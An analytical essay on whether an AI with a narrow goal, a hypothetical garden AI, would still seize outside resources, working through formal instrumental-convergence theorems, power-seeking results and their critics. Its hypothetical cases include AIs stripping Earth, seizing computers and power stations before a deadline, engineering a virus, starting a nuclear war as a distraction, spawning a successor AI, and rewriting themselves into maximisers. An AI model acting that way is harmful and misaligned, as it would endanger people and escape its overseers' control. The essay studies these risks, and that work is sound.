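For sunlight, one can estimate the price of leaving people alone. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. It could leave a hole so that the Earth still got its light. With $R$ for the Earth's radius and $d$ for its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth is

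$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}371\ \text{km}}{2 \times 149{,}600{,}000\ \text{km}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

The essay compares this with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77, which he can easily afford but still refuses to give.

The comparison shows that even a small loss gives the AI some reason not to leave the hole. But the garden AI would probably lose much less value than the fraction suggests, because it would put the first sunlight it collected to the best use and the last half-billionth to the worst. With so little to lose, it could have reason to leave the hole if there were even a slight risk of trouble from the people on Earth otherwise. Both the loss and the risk are tiny, and the premises do not fix the size of either, so they do not settle which is larger.

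The early stages look worse for people, because the AI starts on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that wanted the resources of only a few solar systems would begin with the nearest ones, and could make Earth uninhabitable in the process. It might also see people as a threat, since they could build a rival AI.

At first, the garden might give people some protection. Roses need mild weather and clean air, so an AI that looked after them might look after the local climate too. Bostrom warned against relying on this arrangement. An AI that behaves well because good behaviour is useful will stop as soon as something else is more useful. If the garden AI learned to build a sealed dome with its own air, it would no longer need the climate that people depend on.

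Ciphergoth's factory illustrates the strongest conclusion, that the AI uses everything it can reach. For this to happen, the AI must have at least one use for resources that never runs out, each further star must be worth acquiring even as the benefit shrinks, and nobody else can have got there first. Even then, the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. These conditions are much harder to establish than that the AI needs some of the same things people need. But disproving the factory would not settle whether people are safe. Even if the garden could never use more than one solar system, that system could be ours.

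### Damage without taking

An AI can also harm the area outside its region without wanting anything from it. A participant in a 2012 online discussion about AIs that care only about a limited region gave the example of an AI that makes self-replicating machines. The AI has a system that stops the machines from copying themselves uncontrollably inside its region, but nothing restrains them elsewhere.

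The machines in the garden might be there to kill greenfly. Left alone, they would multiply until they had eaten the roses as well, so the AI builds a control system inside the wall. Building it loses the AI 1 point and saves 40. Extending the system to the surrounding county would lose another point and save nothing, so the AI would do that only if the machines might come back over the wall or eat something it had a use for.

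This argument does not need premise (2), so it holds even if the garden already has all the water, computing power and protection it can use. If something the AI does inside the garden causes harm outside it, and preventing that harm would leave the garden even slightly worse off, a maximiser lets it happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. They argue that an AI that could achieve everything it wanted without killing anyone would not necessarily bother to spare people if it did not care about them.

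## A formal model of agents and regions

The five premises about the garden AI don't settle how much of the outside it would use, or whether a slight concern for the outside would hold it back. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) put a similar argument in a mathematical form that lets one work out answers. It divided the universe into regions, so that an agent could care about some and treat others purely as a means. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work as a poster for a workshop on AI, ethics and society.

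*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* warns that its theorems are not difficult, and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The argument was not obvious to everyone: *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a forum post, expresses surprise that anyone had proved the thesis even in a toy model, and says the proof made its writer slightly more worried about unfriendly AI.

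### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe has $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for every region at once. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there:

$$s_i' = T_i(a_i, s_i)$$

The agent also has a stock of resources $Q$, which might include fuel, machines or techniques. It can send part of this stock, $Q_i$, into region $i$, but it can't send the same item to two places at once. What it sends determines which actions it can take there. Afterwards it gets back a set of resources $N_i(Q_i, a_i, s_i)$, so its next stock is

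$$Q' = \Big(Q \setminus \bigcup_i Q_i\Big) \cup \bigcup_i N_i(Q_i, a_i, s_i)$$

The agent's stock is whatever it held in reserve plus whatever came back from each region. The stock is the only link between regions. For example, an AI might send a bucket to the stream, get back a bucket of water, and send the water into the garden at the next step. Space travel fits the model if the agent can do nothing in a distant region until it has the right equipment.

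A plan lists all the agent's actions and allocations until it stops. The agent compares plans by the final state of the universe, and its utility is the sum of a score $U_i(s_i)$ for each region. It picks a plan with the highest utility among those it has the resources to carry out. The model has no probabilities because the agent knows exactly which final state each plan produces.

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant, so that every state of the region adds the same number $c_i$ to the total. The garden AI is indifferent to every region except the garden. Since only final states count, an AI that cared about each summer's roses would fit the model only if the garden's state included a record of its past.

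### Cheap lunches and free lunches

An action in region $i$ is null if it brings back nothing new, so that $N_i \subseteq Q_i$. An action preserves resources if everything the agent sent in comes back, so that $N_i \supseteq Q_i$.

| The AI sends in | It gets back | Null? | Preserves resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bucket | The bucket, full of water | No | Yes |
| A bucket | The bucket, empty | Yes | Yes |
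| A tank of fuel | A load of timber | No | No |
| A tank of fuel | Nothing | Yes | No |

A null action can still do harm, as it would if the AI used its fuel to burn down the farm and came home with nothing. Taking one bucket of water from a river is non-null but hurts nobody. The theorems are about non-null actions, so they concern whether the agent gets something out of a region, not how much damage it does there.

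A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null, such as repeatedly fetching water from a stream with the same bucket. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that requires the agent to send nothing into the region, like picking up fallen apples in the orchard next door. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if that plan leaves free the resources the cheap lunch requires. For example, the AI can't fetch water with a bucket it is using to carry soil.

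Benson-Tilsen and Soares meant cheap lunches to represent activities that eventually return the resources they use, such as building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later supply. But their definition requires every step to return what the agent put in, so the panels qualify only if building them and recovering the energy count as a single step.

### Three theorems

Let $\Pi^*$ be the set of optimal plans. Theorem 1 applies when the agent is indifferent to region $i$ and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan. It follows that

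$$\exists\, \pi \in \Pi^* : \pi \text{ takes a non-null action in region } i$$

The proof adds the cheap lunch to the optimal plan. The lunch uses only spare resources and returns them, so the rest of the plan can proceed unchanged. The agent doesn't care what happens in region $i$, so the enlarged plan has the same total utility and is also optimal.

Theorem 2 needs a use for what the agent takes. Let $u$ be the highest utility that the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan that gets $v$ from those other regions, and $v > u$. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then

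$$\forall\, \pi \in \Pi^* : \pi \text{ takes a non-null action in region } i$$

To prove this, consider any plan whose actions in region $i$ are all null. It gains no resources from that region, so it is worth at most $u$ in the other regions, plus the constant $c_i$. A plan that takes the cheap lunch and uses the resources it yields is worth $v + c_i$, which is more. A plan with only null actions in region $i$ is therefore never optimal.

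The stream and the well fit this result if we treat their expected utilities as certain values. When the garden is worth 90 without the farm's water and 99 with it, $u = 90$ and $v = 99$, so every optimal plan takes something from the farm's region. When the AI must choose between the stream and a well that makes the garden worth 99.5, $u$ is higher than $v$, so Theorem 2 does not apply.

The difference between "some optimal plan" and "every optimal plan" matters to the people outside. Suppose the garden is already perfect. Picking up the neighbour's apples neither helps nor harms it, so some optimal plans include picking them up and others don't. Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not specify how their agent chooses between equally good plans. The designers could protect the apples with a rule that the AI breaks ties by doing less. That rule would not help in a case covered by Theorem 2, where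 every plan that leaves region $i$ alone has lower utility, so there is no tie to break.

Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about region $i$ to some extent. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region. All optimal plans still take a non-null action there if

$$v > u + \Delta_i$$

Even if taking the resources changed the region from its best state to its worst, the gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss. For a bounded-area utility function, $\Delta_i$ is zero in every outside region, so Theorem 3 reduces to Theorem 2. Theorem 3 is useful for judging the tempting fix of making the AI care slightly about the outside.

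### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X represents disorder. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip one bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its utility is the number of ones at the end, weighted by region.

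Suppose the garden is 0000 with weight 1, and the outside is a single region, 1010, with weight $w$. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the outside alone, its only fuel is the garden, so it burns two of the garden's bits and uses the energy to flip the other two.

| Plan | Garden at the end | Outside at the end | Utility | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.3$ | $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
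| Leave the outside alone | XX11 | 1010 | $2 + 2w$ | 2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Burn the outside's zeros | X111 | 1X1X | $3 + 2w$ | 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Burn all of the outside | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The garden AI has $w = 0$, so it burns everything outside and gets a perfect garden. With $w = 0.3$ it does the same, although losing the two ones outside subtracts 0.6 from its utility. With $w = 0.7$ it keeps those ones and burns only the zeros. It has no reason to keep a zero, because a zero adds nothing to the total whatever the region's weight.

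One can check that no other plan does better. Let $x$ be the number of ones in the garden at the end, $k$ the number of the outside's original ones that survive, and $j$ the number of outside zeros that the agent has flipped to 1. The flips take $x + j$ units of energy. The agent can burn only bits that do not end up as ones, and there are $8 - x - k - j$ of these, so

$$x + j \le 8 - x - k - j \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad 2x + 2j + k \le 8$$

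When $w$ is below 1, a unit of energy does more good in the garden than outside, so $j = 0$. The garden can then have four ones if $k = 0$, but only three if $k$ is 1 or 2, so the totals for $k = 0$, 1 and 2 are 4, $3 + w$ and $3 + 2w$. The agent burns everything outside if $4 > 3 + 2w$, which means $w < 0.5$, and burns only the zeros if $w$ is between 0.5 and 1. The two plans tie at $w = 0.5$.

In the terms of Theorem 3, the garden can reach $u = 2$ on its own and $v = 4$ with all the energy from outside. The best outside state is 1111 and the worst has no ones, so $\Delta = 4w$. The condition is $4 > 2 + 4w$, which again gives $w < 0.5$. The two thresholds agree only because of the numbers in this example, since Theorem 3 guarantees only that the agent burns something. When $w$ is between 0.5 and 1, the theorem does not apply, but the agent still burns the zeros. This is because the theorem's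 condition assumes the largest possible loss of utility from the outside, and burning the zeros causes no such loss.

If the weight is above 1, the agent sacrifices the garden instead. Its best plan turns the outside into 1111 and leaves XXX1 in the garden, for a total of $1 + 4w$. People outside who liked their region as 1010 still don't get what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved more generally that any optimal plan leaves at most one zero in a region with positive weight. They concluded that the agent never leaves a region alone, because it either improves the region by the agent's standards or uses it as fuel. Whether people should fear the improvement depends on how far the agent's standards are from theirs, and nothing in the Bit Universe determines that.

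### Trade and plentiful resources

Several writers had argued that a powerful AI would cooperate with people because it would benefit from doing so. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, and J. Storrs Hall had suggested that an AI would behave ethically to gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that their agent would trade with people, but only while trade gained it more than force would. They thought it reasonable to rely on trade as long as the AI was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it gained what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", it might be able to cover the land with robotic laboratories, and nobody could stop it.

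The reply is sound within the model, but the theorems do not distinguish trade from theft. Buying timber with fuel and stealing the timber are both non-null actions, so Theorem 2 could hold for an AI whose optimal plan consists entirely of fair purchases. To show that the AI prefers theft, one has to show that theft gives it higher utility than trade, which depends on facts about people and weapons that the model's users must supply.

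Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an AI could take the Earth as well as the asteroid belt, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They found this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores roughly another $10^8$ joules per square metre.

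Their answer assumes that the AI still has a use for the Earth after it has taken everything else. In the Bit Universe, they ensured this by making the agent care about every region except one. As long as the regions it cares about contain at least as many zeros as a region has bits, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the remaining region. The garden AI, by contrast, cares about only one region and is indifferent to perhaps a great many others.

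Suppose the garden AI has two outside regions of four bits each, one inhabited and one empty. The garden, 0000, needs four units of energy. The AI can get them from the empty region, the inhabited one, or a mix of both, and these plans are equally good. It could also burn all eight bits and waste half the energy. Theorem 1 applies to the inhabited region, but Theorem 2 does not, because the garden can reach a value of 4 without it. Theorem 2 does apply if we treat the two regions as one, so every optimal plan takes some energy from outside the garden.

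Tipler has a point here. The theorems show that the garden AI uses the outside, but it could still spare the people. If the garden had eight zeros instead of four, the AI would need every bit in both regions and the people would lose theirs. The model also makes taking the Earth look easier than it might be, because the agent can act everywhere at once and has no deadline. Stripping the Earth never delays its work on the asteroids, so even a very poor source of energy is worth having if the AI can use more energy.

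### Limits of the model

People appear in the model only as part of the state of their region, which makes conflict unrealistically safe for the agent. They can use up or destroy what it sends into their region, but they can't touch its reserves or what it has placed elsewhere. In the earlier example, the farmer's bulldozer made taking the stream a bad bargain, but in this model the farmer could never reach the garden wall. If fighting uses up resources, taking water from the farm may no longer be a cheap lunch. Theorem 2 would still be true, but it need not apply, and then it couldn't be used to predict what the AI will do.

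Because regions can't affect each other directly, the model also leaves out side effects, including those that might give the AI a selfish reason to look after its surroundings. Smoke from a fire next door can't drift over the garden, and machines that the AI releases in the garden can't escape into the county. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that independent regions are not entirely realistic, because real physics has no built-in boundaries.

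Their agent also knows the laws of the universe and can find the best plan among any number of possible plans. They admitted that this may have little bearing on which plans a real algorithm would find, but they still expected a sufficiently powerful system to strip a region if a perfect maximiser would do so and the system could work out how. Because the agent faces no uncertainty, it has no reason to check the garden, insure it or stockpile fuel against unlikely dangers. Those were among the garden AI's most lasting uses for extra resources, so the model may understate demand by leaving them out.

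Finally, the agent is not part of the universe it acts on, so it has no hardware that an enemy could destroy and no computer that it could speed up with more metal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested some workarounds, such as representing the agent's death by letting certain states of a region deprive it of all useful actions. They called these solutions ad hoc and hoped for a model that put the agent inside its environment. Part of Bostrom's argument about an AI with a local goal was that it would want more computers and stronger defences, and the 2016 model can represent either only through such workarounds.

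### Most reward functions and the garden's

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results that people often mention alongside the regional model. Its agent moves around a finite set of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The paper defines a state's power, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

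They then asked what "most" reward functions favour. Since there are infinitely many, they took one reward function at a time and counted the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent will end up in shutdown, room A or room B and stay there forever, and the rewards for these states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four.

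In general, suppose that the options after going right include a relabelled copy of all the options after going left, and that the agent can't reach either set of options in any other way. Then for any reward function $r$,

$$\#\{\text{rearrangements of } r \text{ that favour right}\} \ \ge\ \#\{\text{rearrangements of } r \text{ that favour left}\}$$

This result can't settle what the garden AI will do, because rearranging its rewards usually gives it a different kind of goal. Suppose the AI can stay at home, with the garden in flower, or leave for good and let the garden die. If it leaves, it can arrange the outside in any of three ways. The garden AI gives a reward of 1 to the flowering garden and 0 to the other three outcomes, so it stays. If the 1 is moved to each outcome in turn, the agent leaves in three cases out of four. But in those three cases it wants a particular arrangement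 of the outside, which a bounded-area utility function rules out.

Utility functions that depend only on the garden are a small minority. A world with one garden bit and two outside bits has eight possible states. If four of them have value 1 and the others 0, there are 70 ways to choose the four, and the value depends on the garden alone in only two of these. A result that holds for most of the 70 might therefore fail for both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoided this problem by fixing the utility function first and asking what it favours. Their result is narrower, but it is the relevant one for the garden AI.

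Turner and colleagues cautioned that some rearrangements might be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjectured that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the results to many decision procedures that do not find the best plan, including any that depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. Its conclusions still concern what happens across most settings of an agent's goal.

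### Objections from philosophers

Most philosophical criticism of these results concerns what we can predict about an AI when we know almost nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that an AI with random desires would still tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and give itself more choices later, but would not tend to acquire resources. He also distinguished between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, he wrote, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

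Theorem 2 avoids the mistake Gallow describes because it compares whole plans and requires that the resources take little to acquire. Another of his objections does affect the regional model. He counted Benson-Tilsen and Soares among those who define power as having more options, and objected that having more options makes choosing slower and may make other people resentful. In their model, the agent uses no time or resources to think and has no neighbours who could harm it out of resentment, so it never has a reason to turn down an option.

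In an online reply to critics, Gallow said that they should direct their objections at how he spreads probability over desires. We know that the garden AI's desires concern only the garden, which removes much of the uncertainty, but we may still not know which gardens it likes. Suppose it can make 10 different gardens with the resources inside the wall, and 90 more if it also uses outside resources. If every ranking of the 100 is equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that its favourite requires outside resources. This is a version of Gallow's tilt towards more choices, and here having more choices means having more resources. The chance would be much lower if outside resources added only one or two new gardens, or if they were very hard to obtain.

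Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. One difficulty is that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. Theorem 2 does not need such a ranking, because it is enough to know that something outside would allow a better garden.

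The most recent of these critics, Thorstad (2026), focuses on Turner's theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an AI can count sheep but which it can never leave. By the same way of counting, most reward functions would then send the AI to Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. If instead a sensible AI would see that all those states are much alike, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what it would do. The garden AI is an extreme case of the second possibility. It gives the same value to a million different versions of the world outside the same garden, so their number makes no difference. Thorstad adds that a particular agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof", where an involution is one kind of rearrangement.

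Thorstad (2024) discussed the regional model at length in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He accepted as plausible that an AI with no concern for people would strip their region of resources when doing so served its goals. He found this unsurprising, and compared it to how he grinds coffee beans to powder every morning. Thorstad, a leading critic of these theorems, therefore agrees with their conclusion about the garden AI, but he objects to using them to predict what AIs in general will do, including ones that care about people.

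His other objections matter more for an AI with some concern for the outside. He pointed out that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe and could easily give the human region a high weight, and he saw no obvious harm in an agent that moved resources towards people. In the worked example, an agent with a weight above 1 does send energy outwards, but it also turns 1010 into 1111. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers could get the AI to value what people there want. Thorstad described the Bit Universe slightly differently from the original, with an agent that gets energy only by burning ones. This agent looks more dangerous at middle weights. At $w = 0.7$, it would have a reason to destroy the outside's two ones, which the original agent keeps.

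Thorstad also proposed some simple safeguards. In one, the AI estimates the probability that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiplies the action's utility by that probability. Suppose the garden AI estimates this probability at 0.1 for burning everything outside, 0.9 for burning only the zeros and 1 for leaving the outside alone. The three plans are then worth 0.4, 2.7 and 2, so the AI spares the ones but still burns the zeros. He also suggested squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.04, 2.43 and 2 and leads to the same choice. The safeguard works only if the AI's choices depend on what people would think of events outside the wall, so the AI no longer ranks plans by the garden alone.

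## How much a small region could demand

The regional model shows that the garden AI may use resources outside the garden. But whoever sets up the model chooses how many bits the garden needs, so we can't use it to determine whether the AI would want a bucket of water or a galaxy. Ciphergoth had the entire rest of the universe in mind. Physics gives some idea of how much a small region can absorb, and the answer depends on whether the resources have to go into the garden or can help from a distance.

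### What fits inside the wall

If enough mass collects inside a sphere, the sphere becomes a black hole. For a sphere of radius $r$, general relativity puts the limit at

$$M = \frac{r c^2}{2G}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $G$ is the gravitational constant. A sphere with a radius of 1 kilometre can hold about $6.7 \times 10^{29}$ kilograms, a third of the mass of the Sun. The limit grows in proportion to the radius, so a garden with a radius of 50 metres could hold about 18 Jupiters.

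A garden that filled a sphere 1 kilometre in radius with ordinary soil would weigh about $6 \times 10^{12}$ kilograms, roughly a trillionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI that used the outside only to supply the garden could stop after digging up about four cubic kilometres of soil. It could replace the soil every year, but the net amount taken would stay the same because the old soil would go back outside.

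Physicists also think that a sphere of a given size can store only a finite amount of information, about $2 \times 10^{76}$ bits for a radius of 1 kilometre. If they are right, the garden has a finite number of possible states, and at least one of them has the highest score. An AI that adds up the garden's score over a fixed number of years therefore has a highest possible utility, even if its designers never set a cap, whereas the paperclip maximiser can always increase its utility by using another planet.

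These limits don't apply to computers, defences or stored fuel outside the wall, because those don't have to fit into the garden. Average sunlight at the Earth's surface is about 200 watts per square metre, and lighting the 50-metre garden that brightly takes 1.6 megawatts. If the AI could fuse all the hydrogen in a star like the Sun and lose none of the energy, it could light the garden for roughly $10^{31}$ years, and a second star would double that time.

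Whether the AI would want the second star depends on how much it values roses $10^{31}$ years from now. If every year counts equally, the second star is as useful as the first. If the AI discounts the future by even a billionth per year, the extra roses are worth about $e^{-10^{22}}$ times as much as they would be today, and almost any other consideration would outweigh them. When Bostrom argued that discounting need not stop an AI from expanding, he assumed that the benefit of a probe arrives after some fixed delay. Here the delay is enormous, because the garden will not need the second star's fuel until the first star runs out.

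### Deadlines

Designers could also tell the AI that only the next hour counts. To fetch something from a distance, the AI has to send at least a signal, and the thing has to travel back. Neither can go faster than light, so within a time $T$ the AI can fetch nothing from farther away than

$$d = \frac{cT}{2}$$

For one hour, this is half a light-hour, or 540 million kilometres.

| Time that counts | Greatest distance | What lies within it |
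|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun | The Sun and Mars, but not Jupiter |
| 1 day | 87 times that distance | All the planets |
| 10 years | 5 light years | The nearest other stars |
| 150,000 years | 75,000 light years | Nearly all of the Milky Way |

A one-hour deadline would keep the AI away from the rest of the galaxy. A spacecraft carrying cargo at 10 kilometres per second covers 36,000 kilometres in an hour, less than three times the width of the Earth. The AI would also have no time to benefit from deflecting a distant asteroid, and no reason to store fuel for later. But it could still act anywhere on Earth, because a signal can reach any point on the planet in about a tenth of a second. It could use the hour to take over computers and power stations, or to stop people from interfering.

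A deadline can also make the AI less careful. An AI with a one-hour deadline has no reason to save an orchard for next year instead of cutting it down for firewood today. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a player whose AI was supposed to collect bitcoins was told that the AI would have to hurry if it expected to be shut down. The damage might be a few wrecked supercomputers, or it might be that "local conditions now consist of computer".

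In the cheesecake entry in the same thread, the AI had to make one reasonably good cheesecake, as judged by a particular person, within about a day. Finishing in five hours was slightly better than finishing in six. The AI also had to limit its use of the resources it had been given and avoid having a court find within a year that it had broken property law. It gained nothing from making more or better cakes, or from anything that happened after the year ended.

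Another player replied that the AI could engineer a virus to make the judge like a bad cake, and the virus might kill everyone after the second deadline. The player who submitted the entry had good answers. The AI would still have to bake a cake, and the virus would have to use fewer resources than it would take to bake a good cake instead of a bad one. The virus would also have to work within about an hour and escape notice for a year. These answers depend on the resource limit and on the task being easy. The deadlines alone would give the AI no reason to prevent a plague in the second year.

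### Depositing 100 dollars

One entry in that thread was more ambitious because the AI was meant to stop by itself. This capped AI would deposit 100 dollars in a bank account and then shut down. The player specified that the account should have no link to the AI's designer, so that the AI would not force the designer to make the deposit.

A commenter replied, crediting the suggestion to Carl Shulman, that the AI might have a 99.9 per cent chance of success without doing anything fancy and might still add another 0.099 per cent with nanotechnology. The commenter added that the AI could also start a nuclear war to distract anyone who might get in its way, and that it wouldn't matter to the AI if the war destroyed the bank five minutes later. The player answered that hacking one bank after another would be much more reliable than a war, and doubted that people could react quickly enough to need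 distracting. This is a fair answer about the war, but it doesn't show that the AI would leave other people's computers alone.

We can model the remaining doubt. Let $x$ be the amount of outside resources that the AI spends on making sure, in units that each remove about 63 per cent of whatever risk is left. The chance of success is

$$P(x) = 1 - 0.001\,e^{-x}$$

With $x = 0$ this is 99.9 per cent, and with $x = 4.6$ it is 99.999 per cent. The total gain from using more resources can't exceed 0.001, but if the resources are free, the AI always gains by using more of them, because $e^{-x}$ keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

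*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives a more general result. If one set of available plans $\Pi_1$ is contained in a larger set $\Pi_2$, and $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of plan $\pi$, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ \ge\ \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

so extra options can't lower the best value the AI can achieve. This assumes that the old plans stay available, keep their values and incur no additional cost. Actually acquiring resources can take time or provoke a response, and one has to count those effects too. Tarsney relates his own results to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. That covers checking the bank balance a thousand times, as long as checking really is free.

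Other players looked for flaws in the shutdown. One asked whether the AI's nanobots would also have to shut down, or whether they could "continue eating the Earth". Another imagined that the AI would stop just short of its limit, build a second AI to protect the deposit, then finish the job and switch itself off. The second AI would take over the universe as a precaution. Another player thought the AI might raise the money by signing contracts to dispose of toxic waste, leaving its owner to honour them.

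### Putting a price on resources

An obvious remedy is to make the AI pay. If each unit of outside resources lowers its utility by $c$, the AI chooses $x$ to maximise

$$1 - 0.001\,e^{-x} - cx$$

It stops when the next unit would reduce the risk by no more than its price, which happens at

$$x = \ln\!\left(\frac{0.001}{c}\right)$$

If the penalty $c$ per unit of resources is 0.001 or more, the AI takes nothing. Below that, dividing the penalty by ten adds only 2.3 units to the amount it takes. This amount depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the risk. If the chance of failure were $0.001/(1+x)$ instead, the AI would stop at $x = \sqrt{0.001/c} - 1$.

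| Price per unit | Units taken if risk falls as $e^{-x}$ | Units taken if risk falls as $1/(1+x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 4.6 | 9 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 13.8 | 999 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 39.1 | About 316 million |

Nobody knows which curve better fits a real garden. Independent tests for plant disease, each of which catches nine cases in ten, would follow the first. Protection against strange and distant threats might be closer to the second, in which case a designer who set the penalty per unit slightly too low would have a much bigger problem. The size of a unit also matters, because using 13.8 units would be harmless if each were a piece of fencing but not if each were a solar system.

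Putting a price on resources limits an AI's consumption better when its goal is capped than when it is uncapped. Suppose every unit of metal gives a paperclip maximiser the same number of extra paperclips. It buys all the metal there is if the price is below the value of those paperclips, and none if the price is above it. The garden AI gains less from each additional unit of resources, so even a small price eventually exceeds the gain and it stops buying.

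### Where to put the meter

The designers also have to specify whose use of resources counts. Readers discussed this problem in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post about AIs that change the world as little as possible. One proposed a paperclip maker whose utility was the number of paperclips minus a penalty for the negentropy (roughly, usable energy) it used. The reader expected this AI to stop making paperclips when another one was no longer worth the energy, and asked whether there was any good reason to think the design wouldn't work.

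A second reader asked how the designers would measure the energy. If they counted only the energy in the system they meant the AI to use, the AI would have a reason to steal energy from elsewhere. It could also get people to make paperclips with energy that wasn't counted. If the designers counted all the energy in the universe, the AI would stop making paperclips at some point, but it would take over the universe to prevent anyone else from using energy.

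The garden AI has the same problem with water. If it is penalised only for water from the garden's tap, it has a reason to divert the farmer's stream, which has no meter. If the penalty covers all the water used in the county, the farmer's use also lowers the AI's utility. Suppose the penalty is $10^{-5}$ per unit and the neighbours use 1,000 units. Their use then lowers the AI's utility by 0.01, ten times as much as all the remaining risk to the garden. If the AI can cut off their supply by using 50 units itself, it loses 0.0005 and gains 0.01, so it has a reason to attack neighbours it otherwise has no interest in.

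The first reader wanted to count energy against the AI when it thinks and moves, but not when others do. This requires a way to separate the AI's actions from everyone else's. An AI that gets other people to do its work might just be efficient, and the reader thought that an AI not penalized for other people's actions would see them as potential allies who might work for little in return if it was nice to them. The second reader wanted to count other people's energy use too if the AI had influenced their decisions. That requires comparing the energy they used with what they would have used without the AI. Someone also asked in the discussion whether the AI could get stuck calculating how much energy it uses to calculate its energy use.

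The exchange doesn't rule out a workable penalty. The first reader thought the problem might be manageable for an AI with only one way of acting on the world, and a gardening machine with a single metered power cable is fairly close to that. Nobody in the exchange had a satisfactory way to meter an AI that can hire people, write programs and build other machines.

### Good enough plans

Perhaps the AI should satisfice instead of looking for the best plan. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that meets a chosen standard. If the garden AI accepted any plan with at least a 98 per cent chance of flourishing roses, then diverting the stream, which has a 99 per cent chance, would be good enough, and the AI would not need to look for a better plan.

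*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer may not remain one. A satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips has reached it once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But if it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to reach the target. The maximiser's choices will give at least as high an expected number of paperclips as the satisficer's would, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found a very good way to forbid this change.

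Several readers asked why a satisficer that could already reach its target would bother. One of them supplied a case in which it can't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is

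$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$$

which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser first, she will refuse the nine and wait for the ten, and her expected total is exactly 9. She therefore rewrites herself.

One reader replied that Sally could keep her old code if she chose a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine, and stuck to it. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. Another reader objected that when several strategies reach the target, Sally can choose among them by whatever rule she had before, whereas a maximiser has to take the best. The example shows that a hard target can force a satisficer to maximise, but not that a satisficer with an easy target will do so.

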